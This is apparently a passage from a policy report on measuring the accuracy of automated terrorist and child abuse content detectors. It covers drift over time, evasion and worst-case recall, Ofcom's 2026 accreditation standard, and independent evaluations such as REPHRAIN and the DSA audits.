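Testers can measure drift by training a tool only on material from before a certain date and running it on material from each later period. Splitting the material at random hides drift, because some of the newest items end up in the training data. In security research, Pendlebury and colleagues set out three rules for such tests in 2019 under the name TESSERACT. Every training item must be older than every test item, the harmless and malicious items in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test must contain a realistic proportion of malicious items. Without the second rule, a tool tested on harmless videos from 2025 and propaganda from 2017 could score well by recognising footage from old cameras.

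Test design can matter more than the choice of software. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful comparisons of network intrusion detection systems ranked the same algorithms in different orders. Le thought this was most likely because the researchers had run their tests differently.

The threshold has to stay fixed to measure drift. A service may have good reasons to adjust it, such as keeping the number of flags within what its reviewers can handle. But if it lowers the threshold each time the tool finds less, the drift will appear as extra false positives and recall may look stable. The simplest solution is to run a frozen copy of the tool at its original threshold on each new sample, alongside the version in use. The difference between their results also shows how much the updates have helped. A service can't do this if it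 rents a language model from a company that replaces the model and withdraws the old one.

Testers have to measure error rates separately for each period, and a change in recall takes much more work to detect than a change in the false positive rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, they need about 200 terrorist items from each period. If ten in every million uploads are terrorist content, someone would have to find those items among 20 million uploads without relying on the tool. Detecting a doubling of the false positive rate from 0.005% to 0.01% takes about 470,000 harmless uploads per period, but experts would have to check only the ones the tool flagged, about 47 at the higher rate.

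Services can monitor false positives almost continuously but can measure recall only occasionally. Recall is also more likely to drift, and services are less likely to notice when it does.

Experts also need to label a fresh sample in every period and relabel some of the old items. Relabelling helps detect changes in how people label, such as those behind the rise in Meta's bullying figures in 2025, which could otherwise be mistaken for drift in the classifier. Relabelling old items under the current law also separates the effect of legal change from other causes of drift. The table uses invented figures for a tool whose software and threshold have not changed.

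| Test files | Labels follow | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The law in 2024 | 90% |
| The same 2024 files | The law in 2026 | 80% |
| 2026 | The law in 2026 | 65% |

The first two tests use the same files, so the 10-point drop in recall between them comes from changes in the law. The further 15-point drop comes from changes in what people post. Some of these changes may be ordinary and some may be deliberate evasion, and experts would have to examine the missed items to tell them apart. The base rate does not affect the figures in this table, because recall does not depend on it.

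### Hatevolution

No study appears to have used this design on terrorist content. *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (2016) came fairly close. It trained on earlier months of Twitter data and predicted later ones, adding months to the training data at each step. However, its software used 52 features, many of them about behaviour, to detect extremist accounts rather than classify individual posts. Adding training data at each step also measures how much the extra data helps, rather than how fast a fixed tool loses accuracy.

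Research on hate speech has looked at change over time more directly. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022), a study of how long text classifiers stay useful, separates research on changes in word meaning from research on changes in how common each category is. These changes are easy to confuse in practice, as in *Hatevolution*.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models and moderation tools, without extra training, on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean collection. They calculated an F1 score for each year. For 15 of the 20, the score on hateful posts was lower in 2022 than in 2017. GPT-4o, the best overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Most scores on harmless posts rose. The researchers argue that the models rely on older associations between words and so fail to recognise newer ones.

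But the published scores suggest that much of the decline came from a fall in the share of hateful posts. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, did not correctly identify any hateful posts in any year. If it labelled every post harmless, its F1 score on harmless posts was 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is their share of the sample. That score rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the share of harmless posts rose from about 50% to 71%. F1 on hateful posts falls as they become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

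Those shares and GPT-4o's two F1 scores imply that its recall was about 81% in both years and that its false positive rate rose from about 31% to 36%. If both rates had stayed at their 2017 values, its F1 score on hateful posts would have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.64. The falling share of hateful posts therefore explains roughly four fifths of the decline. FLAN-T5-large, a bigger version of the small model, did lose recall, from about 79% to 70%. These estimates assume that the models gave a usable answer for every post. The 2017 sample may also have been small, since the researchers had too little data to include earlier years.

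The design also differs from a test of an ageing classifier. All the models with known training dates had training data running to 2021 or later, so most of the posts were no newer than that data.

A second experiment avoids the base-rate problem. The researchers took 341 pairs of sentences that differed by only one word, which was a recently coined term in one sentence and an established synonym in the other. A reliable model should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models gave different labels for more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so for 9.4%, and Perspective API, a moderation tool, for 2.9%. This is good evidence that new vocabulary alone can change a classifier's decision.

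The models that did best on four standard hate speech tests were not the ones that did best over time. For the yearly scores, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, but every 90% confidence interval included zero. This suggests that a standard test score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle change, but it doesn't establish that a good score predicts a bad one later.

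### ParsHate

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) tested the effect of time over a longer period. The researchers collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year from 2013 to 2022. Half of each year's tweets were a random sample. For the other half, they picked equal numbers from each band of an existing classifier's scores, to include borderline cases. Three native speakers labelled every tweet and judged 31% hateful. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69.

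The researchers then compared a model trained on other Persian tweets from 2020 to early 2023 with one trained on tweets from all ten years. They also tested GPT-5 without extra training. The table gives F1 scores for selected years.

| Year of test tweets | Trained on 2020–2023 | Trained on all ten years | GPT-5, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9% | 64.0% | 59.9% |
| 2015 | 65.2% | 77.3% | 50.6% |
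| 2017 | 69.2% | 80.6% | 57.7% |
| 2019 | 85.3% | 88.4% | 75.7% |
| 2022 | 88.4% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| All years | 74.8% | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The model trained on recent tweets scored 30 points lower on tweets from 2013 than on tweets from 2022. Most of that gap arose because the early tweets were harder to classify, not because of drift. The model trained on every year also scored 26 points lower on the 2013 tweets, and GPT-5 scored 31 points lower. Bokaei and colleagues found that the early tweets had a more varied vocabulary, partly because they mentioned more names. Hateful tweets were probably also rarer in the early years, which lowers the score.

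Comparing the first two columns within the same year gives a fairer measure of drift. Training on the wrong period lowered the score by 6 points in 2013, about 12 in 2015 and 11 in 2017, but only 3 in 2019. In 2020 and 2021, which its training data covered, the model trained on recent tweets did slightly better than the other model. The loss was therefore large when the training data was several years away from the test data and close to zero when the periods overlapped.

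This test applies a newer model to older tweets, while a service needs to know how well a tool will classify future content. The two may not be equally hard, because a newer model's training data may include the forgotten names in old tweets but can't include groups that don't exist yet. Each year's test set was also only about 200 tweets, so differences of two or three points may be chance.

Both studies concern hate speech. Official terrorist videos probably change more slowly than insults, but supporters' slang may change just as quickly. The studies support regular retesting of text classifiers, but they don't show how quickly a terrorist content classifier would lose accuracy.

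### Malware as a better-measured parallel

Security researchers have much more data on drift because they keep dated archives of malicious software. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. They trained four common types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for a first test, and then tested them on all the later years.

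The results for LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, were typical of the four. The precision column is calculated from the published error rates for a set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps.

| Date of test apps | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged | Precision on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 96% |
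| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 97% |

Recall fell from 98% to 36% while precision hardly changed. Haque and colleagues think false alarms stayed low because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. A company that published only its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, would have reported consistently excellent results for a decade. Meta's published precision figures could hide a similar fall in recall.

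Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022 and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. The figures for the later periods are averages over years that differed widely. They therefore don't support a fixed yearly loss that could be applied to other tools. A yearly test could also miss a sudden drop for months.

The amount of drift also depends on the material. On an older collection of apps, from 2012 to 2018, the same type of classifier missed 22% in its first test, 48% a year later and 45% over the following four years. *DRIFT* (2026) found a similar pattern in three detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically. The detectors were trained on one year's data and tested on later years up to 2025, and all three missed sharply more as the gap between training and testing widened.

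Malware detectors could drift faster or more slowly than terrorist content classifiers. People who write malware make money by getting past detectors, so they may adapt faster than propagandists do. The developers in these tests also never updated the software, whereas large platforms regularly retrain theirs. But nobody disputes in court whether a piece of malware belongs on a list, so malware detectors don't drift for that reason. Malware research is a good guide to the pattern of failure, in which misses increase and false alarms do not, but a poor guide to the size of the effect on a terrorist content classifier.

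### Evasion, average recall and worst-case recall

People who want to spread banned material alter it to get past the tools that block it. A test on ordinary uploads measures average recall, which combines their uploads with those of the much larger number of people who don't try to hide anything. Worst-case recall is the tool's recall on the type of altered material it detects least well.

Facebook said in March 2019 that it had removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch attack video in the first 24 hours, and had blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. About 80% of the copies it found therefore never appeared on the site. That is a good rate for a new video, but roughly 300,000 copies were posted and stayed up until Facebook removed them.

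The 80% is also best read as an approximate upper limit on recall, because it leaves out any copies that Facebook had not found by the end of the day. If there were another 200,000 of those, the company would have blocked 1.2 million out of 1.7 million, or 71%. The true figure is unknown.

Counting copies gives the most weight to the versions that people shared most. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. It could have blocked every copy of the few most popular versions, missed the hundreds of rarer ones, and still reported a high percentage. A recall figure per version would show the gap, but Facebook did not publish one.

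The average can change while the tool stays the same. In an invented example, people have altered some of 1,000 copies of a banned video to avoid detection.

| | Copies | Blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Altered | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 911 | 91% |

If half of the copies were altered instead of a tenth, the tool would block 595 of the 1,000, and its average recall would fall from 91% to about 60%, even though its recall on altered copies and on unaltered copies would stay the same. A published recall of 91% is therefore valid only while few people try to evade the tool, and they have more reason to try once it is in use.

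The average is even less informative when users can try repeatedly. If a tool blocks 90% of altered files and a user uploads ten different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the tool's errors are independent. In practice, the user can learn from each failure, so the chance may well be higher.

To estimate worst-case recall, testers need to choose a range of alterations before seeing any results, measure recall separately for each, and report the lowest figure next to the average. Small samples bias the lowest figure downward. If a tool's recall were exactly 80% on each of 20 kinds of alteration, and testers tried 50 files of each kind, the lowest of the 20 results would typically be about 69% by chance. Testers can correct for this by retesting the kind with the lowest result on new files.

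A more serious error is that the measured worst case may be better than the real one, because testers can't include alterations that nobody has thought of yet. The range of alterations they test also has to change over time. If a developer has trained a tool on last year's alterations, it will do well on a test that repeats them, but its score will be a poor guide to its accuracy in the coming year.

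Publishing recall for each type of alteration risks showing evaders which ones work. A government or company could instead publish the average recall, the lowest recall and the number of alterations tested, without naming the alteration that produced the lowest. Regulators and outside testers could see the full results in confidence. The public would then know how much a determined user could get past the tool, but would still have to trust that the testers had chosen a demanding range of alterations.

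## What does the UK's 2026 accuracy standard require?

To meet the UK's accuracy standard, the developer of a detection tool must submit documents showing how it built, tested and maintains the tool. The documents must include the tool's false positive rate, but there is no maximum rate. Ofcom can accredit a tool without an independent test, although developers get better marks if an outsider has verified their results.

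The UK government published the standard on 4 September 2026. The scores and weights described here come from the draft that Ofcom issued with its advice on 8 May. The Secretary of State decides the final text after receiving that advice, so the published version may differ in its details.

### When Ofcom can order a service to use a tool

The standard exists to support Technology Notices, which Ofcom can send to social media services and search engines when it considers this necessary and proportionate. Any tool a notice requires must be accredited, either by Ofcom or by another body it appoints.

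A terrorism notice covers only what users communicate publicly, while a notice about child abuse material can also cover private messages. For child abuse material, Ofcom can instead order a provider to do its best to develop or find a suitable tool. Ofcom has no such alternative for terrorism under the Act, so it can't issue a terrorism notice until a terrorism tool passes accreditation.

Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must commission a report from a "skilled person". It may ask them how the provider already looks for terrorist content, how common such content is on the service and where an accredited tool would fit in. Ofcom thinks it is unlikely to issue a notice if the provider's own tools already work well enough. The provider receives a warning notice and can object before Ofcom decides. Ofcom must also consider users' freedom of expression, privacy law and whether a less intrusive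 measure would achieve a similar result.

Developers apply for accreditation voluntarily. The NSPCC, a children's charity, and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, wanted accreditation to become a recognised quality mark. Ofcom rejected the idea because accreditation shows only that it could consider a tool for a notice, not that it endorses the tool.

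### From the first research to the published standard

Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit tools for detecting terrorist or child abuse content. In May 2023 it commissioned the consultancy PUBLIC to study 11 accreditation schemes in five other industries. Ofcom's consultation, *Technology Notices*, ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025. From April to August 2025, PUBLIC used 24 interviews, among other sources, to work out how an accreditation scheme would run and what it would cost. Ofcom was still preparing its advice when it wrote its annual report for 2025.

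Parts of the scheme were unfinished when Ofcom gave its advice in May 2026. Ofcom had not decided whether to assess tools itself or appoint someone else, or how a software update would affect a tool's accreditation. It had published only sample questions for developers. It also acknowledged that suitable technology "may not currently exist", but said it did not need to reach a view on this yet.

As of early December 2026, Ofcom does not appear to have accredited any tool or issued any notice. It must report every year on the tools it is considering or has accredited, so its 2026 report should show its progress.

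### How the scoring works

The draft has four principles, divided into 16 objectives.

| Principle | Objectives | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Performance metrics; quality of datasets; consistent results across settings; comparison with expert human judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | Finding and reducing bias; careful data processing; decisions that Ofcom and companies can understand | 30% |
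| Robustness | Secure development; performance over time; recovery from failures; reliability across services and devices; resistance to evasion and other threats | 30% |
| Maintainability | Managing risks and updates; quality assurance; data retention; customer feedback | 10% |

Under each objective, the developer answers a set of questions and supplies evidence. The assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate. There are no grades in between. The score for an objective is

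100 × (sum of the grades) ÷ (5 × number of questions).

The score for a principle uses the same formula on all the questions under that principle, so an objective with more questions counts for more. To pass, a tool needs:

- at least 80 out of 100 for performance metrics
- at least 40 for each of the other 15 objectives
- at least 60 for each principle
- at least 60 overall, where the overall score is 0.3 × technical performance + 0.3 × fairness + 0.3 × robustness + 0.1 × maintainability.

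The overall minimum has no effect because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle must also have a weighted average of at least 60. The weights therefore can't change whether a tool passes, and would matter only if someone used the overall scores to rank tools.

The other minimums do exclude weak applications. A developer who earned 1 point on every question would score 20 and fail everything. To reach 60 on a principle, a developer needs full marks on half the questions and 1 point on each of the rest. Meeting the minimum for every objective isn't enough either. If the four technical objectives had equal numbers of questions, a tool that scored 80 for performance metrics and 40 for each of the other three would average 50 and fail.

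Ofcom words the questions, which are not part of the standard, and can make accreditation easier or harder by changing them without the Secretary of State's approval.

The draft makes an exception for developers who never see the data their tools learn from or screen. If Ofcom accepts that a developer has a valid reason for having no evidence, it leaves the affected questions out of the score. The exception can apply to two of the three fairness objectives, those on bias and data processing. A tool could then pass the fairness principle solely because people can understand how it reaches its decisions, with no evidence under that principle on whether it wrongly flags Arabic posts more often than English ones.

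### How a tool could pass with no study over time

Ofcom published five sample questions for performance metrics. The table gives invented grades for a tool whose developer has never studied how its accuracy changes.

| Question | Evidence needed for full marks | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Independently verified results on large and varied data, with false positives broken down by type of content and language | 5 |
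| Unusual cases | Analysis of where the tool errs most, and independent evaluations showing that error rates have fallen | 5 |
| Performance over time | Detailed studies over an extended period | 0 |
| Characteristics of the input | Tests on a wide range of inputs, such as high- and low-definition images | 5 |
| Confidence scores | Reliable scores for all relevant types of content, with effective procedures for doubtful cases | 5 |

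The grades add up to 20 out of 25, which is exactly 80, so the tool passes this objective. A developer with full marks on three questions and 1 point on each of the other two would score 17 out of 25, or 68, and fail. A developer therefore needs full marks on four of these five questions and can submit nothing for the fifth.

Allowing a gap helps new products, because a developer can't have a long record for a tool it has just finished. Ofcom also reworded some objectives to avoid penalising tools that are not yet widely used. A study shorter than six months earns 1 point, and Ofcom would prefer one longer than a year. But a tool that scores well at accreditation could be much less accurate a few years later, as the ageing malware classifiers were.

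Under the robustness principle, developers must also provide evidence of consistent performance over time, and they are asked to monitor and report any decline. The minimum score for that objective is only 40, so if it had five questions, full marks on two and nothing on the other three would be enough. When a consultation respondent complained that it was unclear how to measure consistency, Ofcom pointed to its sample questions, which ask for testing procedures and records of performance across software updates. Such records could show that an update had not broken a tool without showing whether the tool still recognised new propaganda.

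The scoring formula would also let a developer score zero on the overall performance question, where it must give the false positive rate, and still reach 80 with full marks on the other four questions. Ofcom calls the rate mandatory, so an assessor would presumably reject the application, but the draft scoring rules contain no exception for a mandatory item. They also don't disqualify a developer for one misleading answer, which earns zero.

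The sample questions also require independent verification for full marks on overall performance, and independent evaluations for full marks on unusual cases. A developer can do badly on only one question, so it needs some outside checks, but it can choose who does the checking and on what data.

### A false positive rate with no maximum

The draft uses the standard definition of the false positive rate, so developers can't substitute the share of removals that users successfully appealed. However, developers have to report the rate only to Ofcom, and the draft does not require anyone to publish it.

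Ofcom justifies its flexible approach mainly by saying that tools are accredited before anyone knows which service will use them. It also wanted principles that would suit many kinds of technology and both terrorism and child abuse material, and standards that were "not unduly high". When respondents raised the risk of false positives, Ofcom replied that developers must report their false positive rate, and that it would consider this rate before issuing a notice.

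The argument about timing is sound for precision, which varies with the base rate, but weaker for the false positive rate, which varies only with the kinds of harmless content people post. A fixed limit is also workable, since YouTube's engineers gave the Home Office one for its 2018 tool.

Under the draft, tools with false positive rates of 0.005% (the Home Office tool's rate) and 1% could both earn full marks if their developers had documented them equally well. On a service with 100 terrorist items in every million uploads, fewer than one in 100 of the flags from the tool with the 1% rate would be correct. An assessor could mark that tool down, because developers must use their results to show that a tool is suitable for its intended setting, but the draft contains no figure that would require the assessor to do so.

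The draft sets no minimum for recall either. The false positive rate is the only compulsory measure, and developers choose the other "appropriate" measures. The results must still show that the tool can detect terrorist content, which rules out a program that flags nothing.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned that a weak standard could cause unjustified harm, for example through a false positive that wrongly associates someone with terrorist content. It supported a robust standard and an independent evaluation of developers' evidence, which the audit provides by having an assessor read and grade the documents. A blog post on b2fxxx (2025) called for a higher accuracy threshold because too many false positives would flood the police with reports about innocent people.

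### Why Ofcom chose an audit over testing

In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom considered adding independent performance testing after the audit, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would run competing tools on the same data. In May 2026 it recommended only the audit. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom had rejected mandatory testing for now for legal, technical and cost reasons.

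PUBLIC had found that testing would be the most complex and expensive part of the scheme. Ofcom also feared that the extra cost would deter developers from applying. If few tools gained accreditation, a service that received a notice would have little choice and might pay a high price. One respondent described this risk as an accidental oligopoly.

Test data was another difficulty. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime, thought testing every tool on the same data could build trust, but asked who would supply, check and legally store it. Ofcom had examined these problems in its 2024 annexes, including how to keep the data up to date.

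The legal problem mostly affects tests of recall, because only they need a large collection of illegal material. An assessor could test the false positive rate on ordinary uploads. Harmless items that resemble propaganda would take more work to collect, but most, such as news reports, are lawful to hold. An independent test limited to false positives would therefore have been cheaper and legally simpler than the one Ofcom rejected, and would have measured the error that most worried the ICO and the rights groups.

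Ofcom also considered a compromise in which developers would run their own tests on a dataset Ofcom had chosen. It objected that it would have no straightforward way to tell whether a developer had run the tests honestly or processed the data to improve the result. That is a good reason to distrust developers' own tests, but it applies equally to tests on data that developers choose themselves, which supply much of the evidence in the audit. An assessor who ran the tool would not have this problem. The audit's main safeguards are outside verification, the zero grade for misleading evidence, and a requirement that a senior person at the company sign off the application.

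Ofcom may still commission tests before issuing a notice. It has promised only to consider, case by case, whether it needs "independent compatibility testing" of the tool on the service in question. Such a test could be more informative than one at accreditation, since it could use the service's real mix of content.

### Objections from companies, police and rights groups

The table lists five of the many other points that respondents to the consultation raised. Open Rights Group is a digital-rights organisation whose supporters responded as part of a campaign, and Cyacomb makes detection software.

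| Respondent | Request | Ofcom's reply |
|---|---|---|
| X | Evaluate tools continuously, and on X itself | Nobody knows at accreditation which service will use a tool |
| NCA | Fix the ratio of harmless to illegal items in test data | Developers can choose their data but must show that it is suitable |
| Google | Accept the measures that platforms already report under the EU's Digital Services Act | They could be useful evidence |
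| Open Rights Group | Assess the risks that scanning creates, such as weaker encryption | These depend on the service, so Ofcom will consider them before issuing a notice |
| Cyacomb | Accredit hash matching in general | The Act requires accreditation of individual products |

Ofcom gave a similar answer to requests for a human rights assessment. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and others wanted accreditation to include one, and some suggested the REPHRAIN evaluation of tools for encrypted services as a model. Ofcom agreed that an assessment is necessary, but will carry it out only when it knows which service would have to use the tool.

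This is reasonable for questions that depend on the service, such as whether a tool would break its encryption. It is less convincing for errors that a tool would make anywhere. A classifier that can't distinguish an Arabic news report from propaganda will have that weakness on every service that carries Arabic news. An assessor could discover this once, at accreditation, and the result could inform every later decision about the tool.

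Many responses focused mainly on encryption, but it matters less for terrorism than for child abuse material because terrorism notices don't cover private messages. Open Rights Group and the Internet Society raised another security objection that does apply to public posts, warning that attackers might recreate images from their hashes. GIFCT, however, describes its hashes as irreversible. Ofcom thinks that the security objectives cover the risk of leaks, and that other risks from a tool should be considered in the decision on a notice.

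A bigger gap in the standard is that it doesn't cover the lists of hashes. One respondent told Ofcom that shared databases, including GIFCT's, contain wrong entries. Videntifier, which supplies hash matching technology, suggested accrediting particular high-quality databases for use with the tools. Ofcom declined because accreditation covers a product, not the list it uses. An accredited product could therefore still flag harmless files if its list contains wrong entries. Ofcom says it would consider the quality of a database before issuing a notice, and could require a service to use a specific one.

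Google worried about leaks from the accreditation process, since developers would have to explain how they catch people who try to evade detection. It wanted any outside assessor to prove that it could protect the documents developers submit and had no ties to developers of detection tools. The NCA asked for public checks on conflicts of interest. Ofcom agreed that these factors would be relevant if it appointed an outside body.

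### Hash matching under the codes of practice

Ofcom can also promote automated detection by recommending a kind of technology in a code of practice. Tools that services adopt under a code don't need accreditation, and the accuracy standard does not cover them. Because a notice goes to a particular provider while a code can cover many services, hash matching for terrorism content will probably reach far more users through the code than through notices.

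The recommendation is not yet in force. Ofcom consulted on the wider package of measures in 2025 (Ofcom, *Online Safety*, 2025) and announced its decisions on 16 November 2026. On the same day, Murray told Parliament that he was laying a new code on proactive technologies and amendments to four existing codes (*Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to consider them. If neither House objects, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. They can't take effect before mid-January 2027, even if the 40 days run without a break.

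Neither Ofcom's announcement nor Murray's statement includes a maximum error rate for terrorism matching. Ofcom's parallel measure for intimate images suggests what conditions it might attach. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), dated 15 May, would apply that measure to large general search engines. The measure distinguishes verified hashes from unverified ones, and Ofcom expects providers to use the technology effectively. If Ofcom took the same approach to terrorism, services would need to know which hashes were verified. That would be difficult with GIFCT's database, where members have given feedback on only about 2% of entries.

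The legal objection to measures of this kind is that they may be too vague. Ofcom's draft guidance on proactive technology asks providers to balance false positives against false negatives. SCL argues that, before proportionality is considered, human rights law requires any interference with speech to be "prescribed by law", meaning that the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee how they will apply. An instruction to balance the two kinds of error without a figure may not meet that test. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on recommending proactive technology for a wider range of harms.

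## Does it matter who does the testing?

Who runs a test seems to matter less than what the tester can see and whether anyone publishes the results. Insiders produced two of the worst figures for terrorism detection, which showed that 77% of Facebook's flags on Arabic posts were wrong and that Russia's neural network had 14% precision on ISIL texts. The public learned of these figures only through a whistleblower and a hack. Outsiders publish freely but have rarely had enough access to measure an error rate. Nobody appears to have independently tested a terrorist content classifier on the same material as its developer, so it is unknown how much the result would change with a different tester.

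### What each kind of evaluator can see

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it has measured | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that paid for the tool (Home Office) | The tool, its developer and the test results | Recall and false positive rate for Daesh videos, through its contractor | Two headline rates, with none for news, prayer or war footage |
| Regulator (Ofcom, German media authorities) | Developers' documents; in Germany, every find and the staff's decision on it | Ofcom, no tool so far; the German authorities, numbers of violations | Standards and guidance; counts of violations without precision |
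| Auditor that the company pays (EY, KPMG, Deloitte) | Internal records, staff and samples of code | Whether procedures exist and work as described | Long reports, usually with no opinion on algorithms |
| Outside researchers and campaigners (Human Rights Watch, the HateDay team) | Public posts, saved copies and public detectors | The share of cited links that vanished; the precision of public detectors | Methods, sample sizes and results |

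Some evaluators combine features of several rows. The US Homeland Security inspector general, for example, had inside access but published only a redacted review. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights and the Dutch evaluators interviewed officials and companies, but neither ran a tool.

### REPHRAIN's evaluation of tools for encrypted messages

The nearest example of academics assessing state-commissioned detectors concerns child abuse images. In September 2021 the British government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund for tools that could work alongside end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and receiver read a message. The government's *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse* described a £555,000 competition with five winning projects. Most of the tools used client-side scanning, which checks pictures on the user's own device before encryption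 or after decryption.

The ministry responsible, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on online privacy and harm, to evaluate all five. Peersman, Tomas Llanos and colleagues published the evaluation in February 2023 as *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). In *Evaluation Report*, a web page announcing the publication, REPHRAIN said that to its knowledge this was the first independent public evaluation of such industry tools.

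The researchers published draft criteria on 24 March 2022, took comments for two weeks and issued the final version in July. Slides with almost the same title, by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, give the questions behind each criterion. The table shows a selection.

| Criterion | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Human-centred | Who receives reports, and what triggers them? Did users help with the design? |
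| Human rights impact | Could a less intrusive tool do the job? What redress follows a wrongful block? |
| Security | What protects the tool against attack or abuse? |
| Performance, robustness and scalability | How do the developers define and measure false positives? How realistic is their test data? |
| Explainability, transparency, auditability and provenance | Who can audit the model and the lists of known images? |
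| Disputability and accountability | Can users challenge a decision in good time? |
| Fairness | Does the tool work for victims of every age, gender and ethnicity? |
| State of the art | Does the tool draw on the latest research? |
| Maintainability | Can the developers easily update, fix or replace it? |

From October 2022 to January 2023, the team assessed each tool against these criteria. It used project descriptions, regular progress reports, a risk register and review sessions with the suppliers, and recorded which safeguards were present or absent. It did not aim to endorse or reject any tool.

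The researchers did not have the code and could not run the tools. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, explained the consequences in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation*, a review for the blog Bentham's Gaze. The team could not establish false positive or false negative rates, and said that it could not evaluate the tools' effectiveness, robustness, performance or scalability. This left the fourth criterion, the one closest to error rates, largely unanswered. Boiten had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant and was working with one of its members, but wrote frankly about this limit.

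The documents revealed weaknesses in design. The developers generally had no plan for the number of false alarms at scale and no way for users to appeal. Because real abuse images are so hard to obtain lawfully, some projects used substitutes. One used adult pornography, and two combined nudity detection with an estimate of age from the face. The second method will miss any abuse image without a visible face and may flag lawful pictures of young-looking adults.

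The team also concluded that nobody could guarantee the confidentiality of messages if software checked them all before encryption. According to the University of Bristol's *Online Safety Bill undermines privacy online, say UK's top cyber security experts* (2023), the tools had no built-in safeguard against being reused to monitor other communications. Claudia Peersman, who led the evaluation, said that no existing detection tool could recognise victims of all ethnic, age and gender groups, because the training data was not diverse enough.

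In the summer of 2023 the Home Secretary wrote that the programme had shown that detection in encrypted environments was technically feasible. REPHRAIN's director, Awais Rashid, replied that the technology was "not fit as a solution". Both statements can be true, since a tool can detect some images and still be unfit to scan everyone's messages. Neither statement was based on an independently measured error rate.

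The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) reported that none of the five prototypes had satisfied the nine criteria, and recommended that Ofcom apply all nine to any candidate tool. Ofcom considers its accreditation standard a close match to the criteria on performance, fairness and maintainability. Both assessments also rely on documents. Ofcom's assessors should learn more than REPHRAIN did, because applicants must submit test results, but like REPHRAIN they may not run the tool themselves.

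According to Safe Online, which invests in child protection projects, one of REPHRAIN's main findings is that evaluators must tailor their framework to a tool's purpose and setting, or they may approve unsuitable tools. Ofcom, by contrast, accredits a tool before anyone knows which service will use it.

### The second round of funded tools

The government funded three more projects in 2023 to detect links to child abuse material. This time it hired PUBLIC, the consultancy that later studied accreditation for Ofcom, to evaluate them. The error figures in PUBLIC's *Evaluation of Safety Tech Challenge Fund Round 2* (2024) come from a survey of the companies. C4FF reported 97% accuracy. Vistalworks reported 93% accuracy, precision of about 100%, 5% false positives and under 2% false negatives.

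The Vistalworks figures can't all come from one test. If 5% of all items were false positives, precision could not exceed 95%. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of harmless items and missed under 2% of illegal ones, accuracy would be at least 95%. The company may have used different data for different measures. PUBLIC warned that the figures needed independent verification and that readers should not compare the companies, but it judged accuracy above 90% good enough for early pilots with human review.

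PUBLIC itself said that a test in an independent laboratory was missing. It had begun work in March 2024, as the projects were ending, with a small budget and little realistic test data. Nobody had set common measures before the companies started.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. These audits have so far provided almost no information about the accuracy of automated moderation. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. EY said it declined because algorithms may not work consistently or precisely, which Holznagel saw as a reason to examine them.

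The same disclaimer weakens any approval of a company's published error rates. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the Act specifies neither the correct labels nor the data for measuring accuracy. An auditor can confirm that a company published a figure without knowing whether the figure is right.

For Facebook, EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the European Commission was investigating, including parts of the article on complaint handling. This gap matters because most published counts of wrong removals come from complaints. In its agreement with Meta, EY had also ruled out giving legal interpretations. Its report did include Meta's own benchmark for a "timely" answer to a complaint, which is 72 hours.

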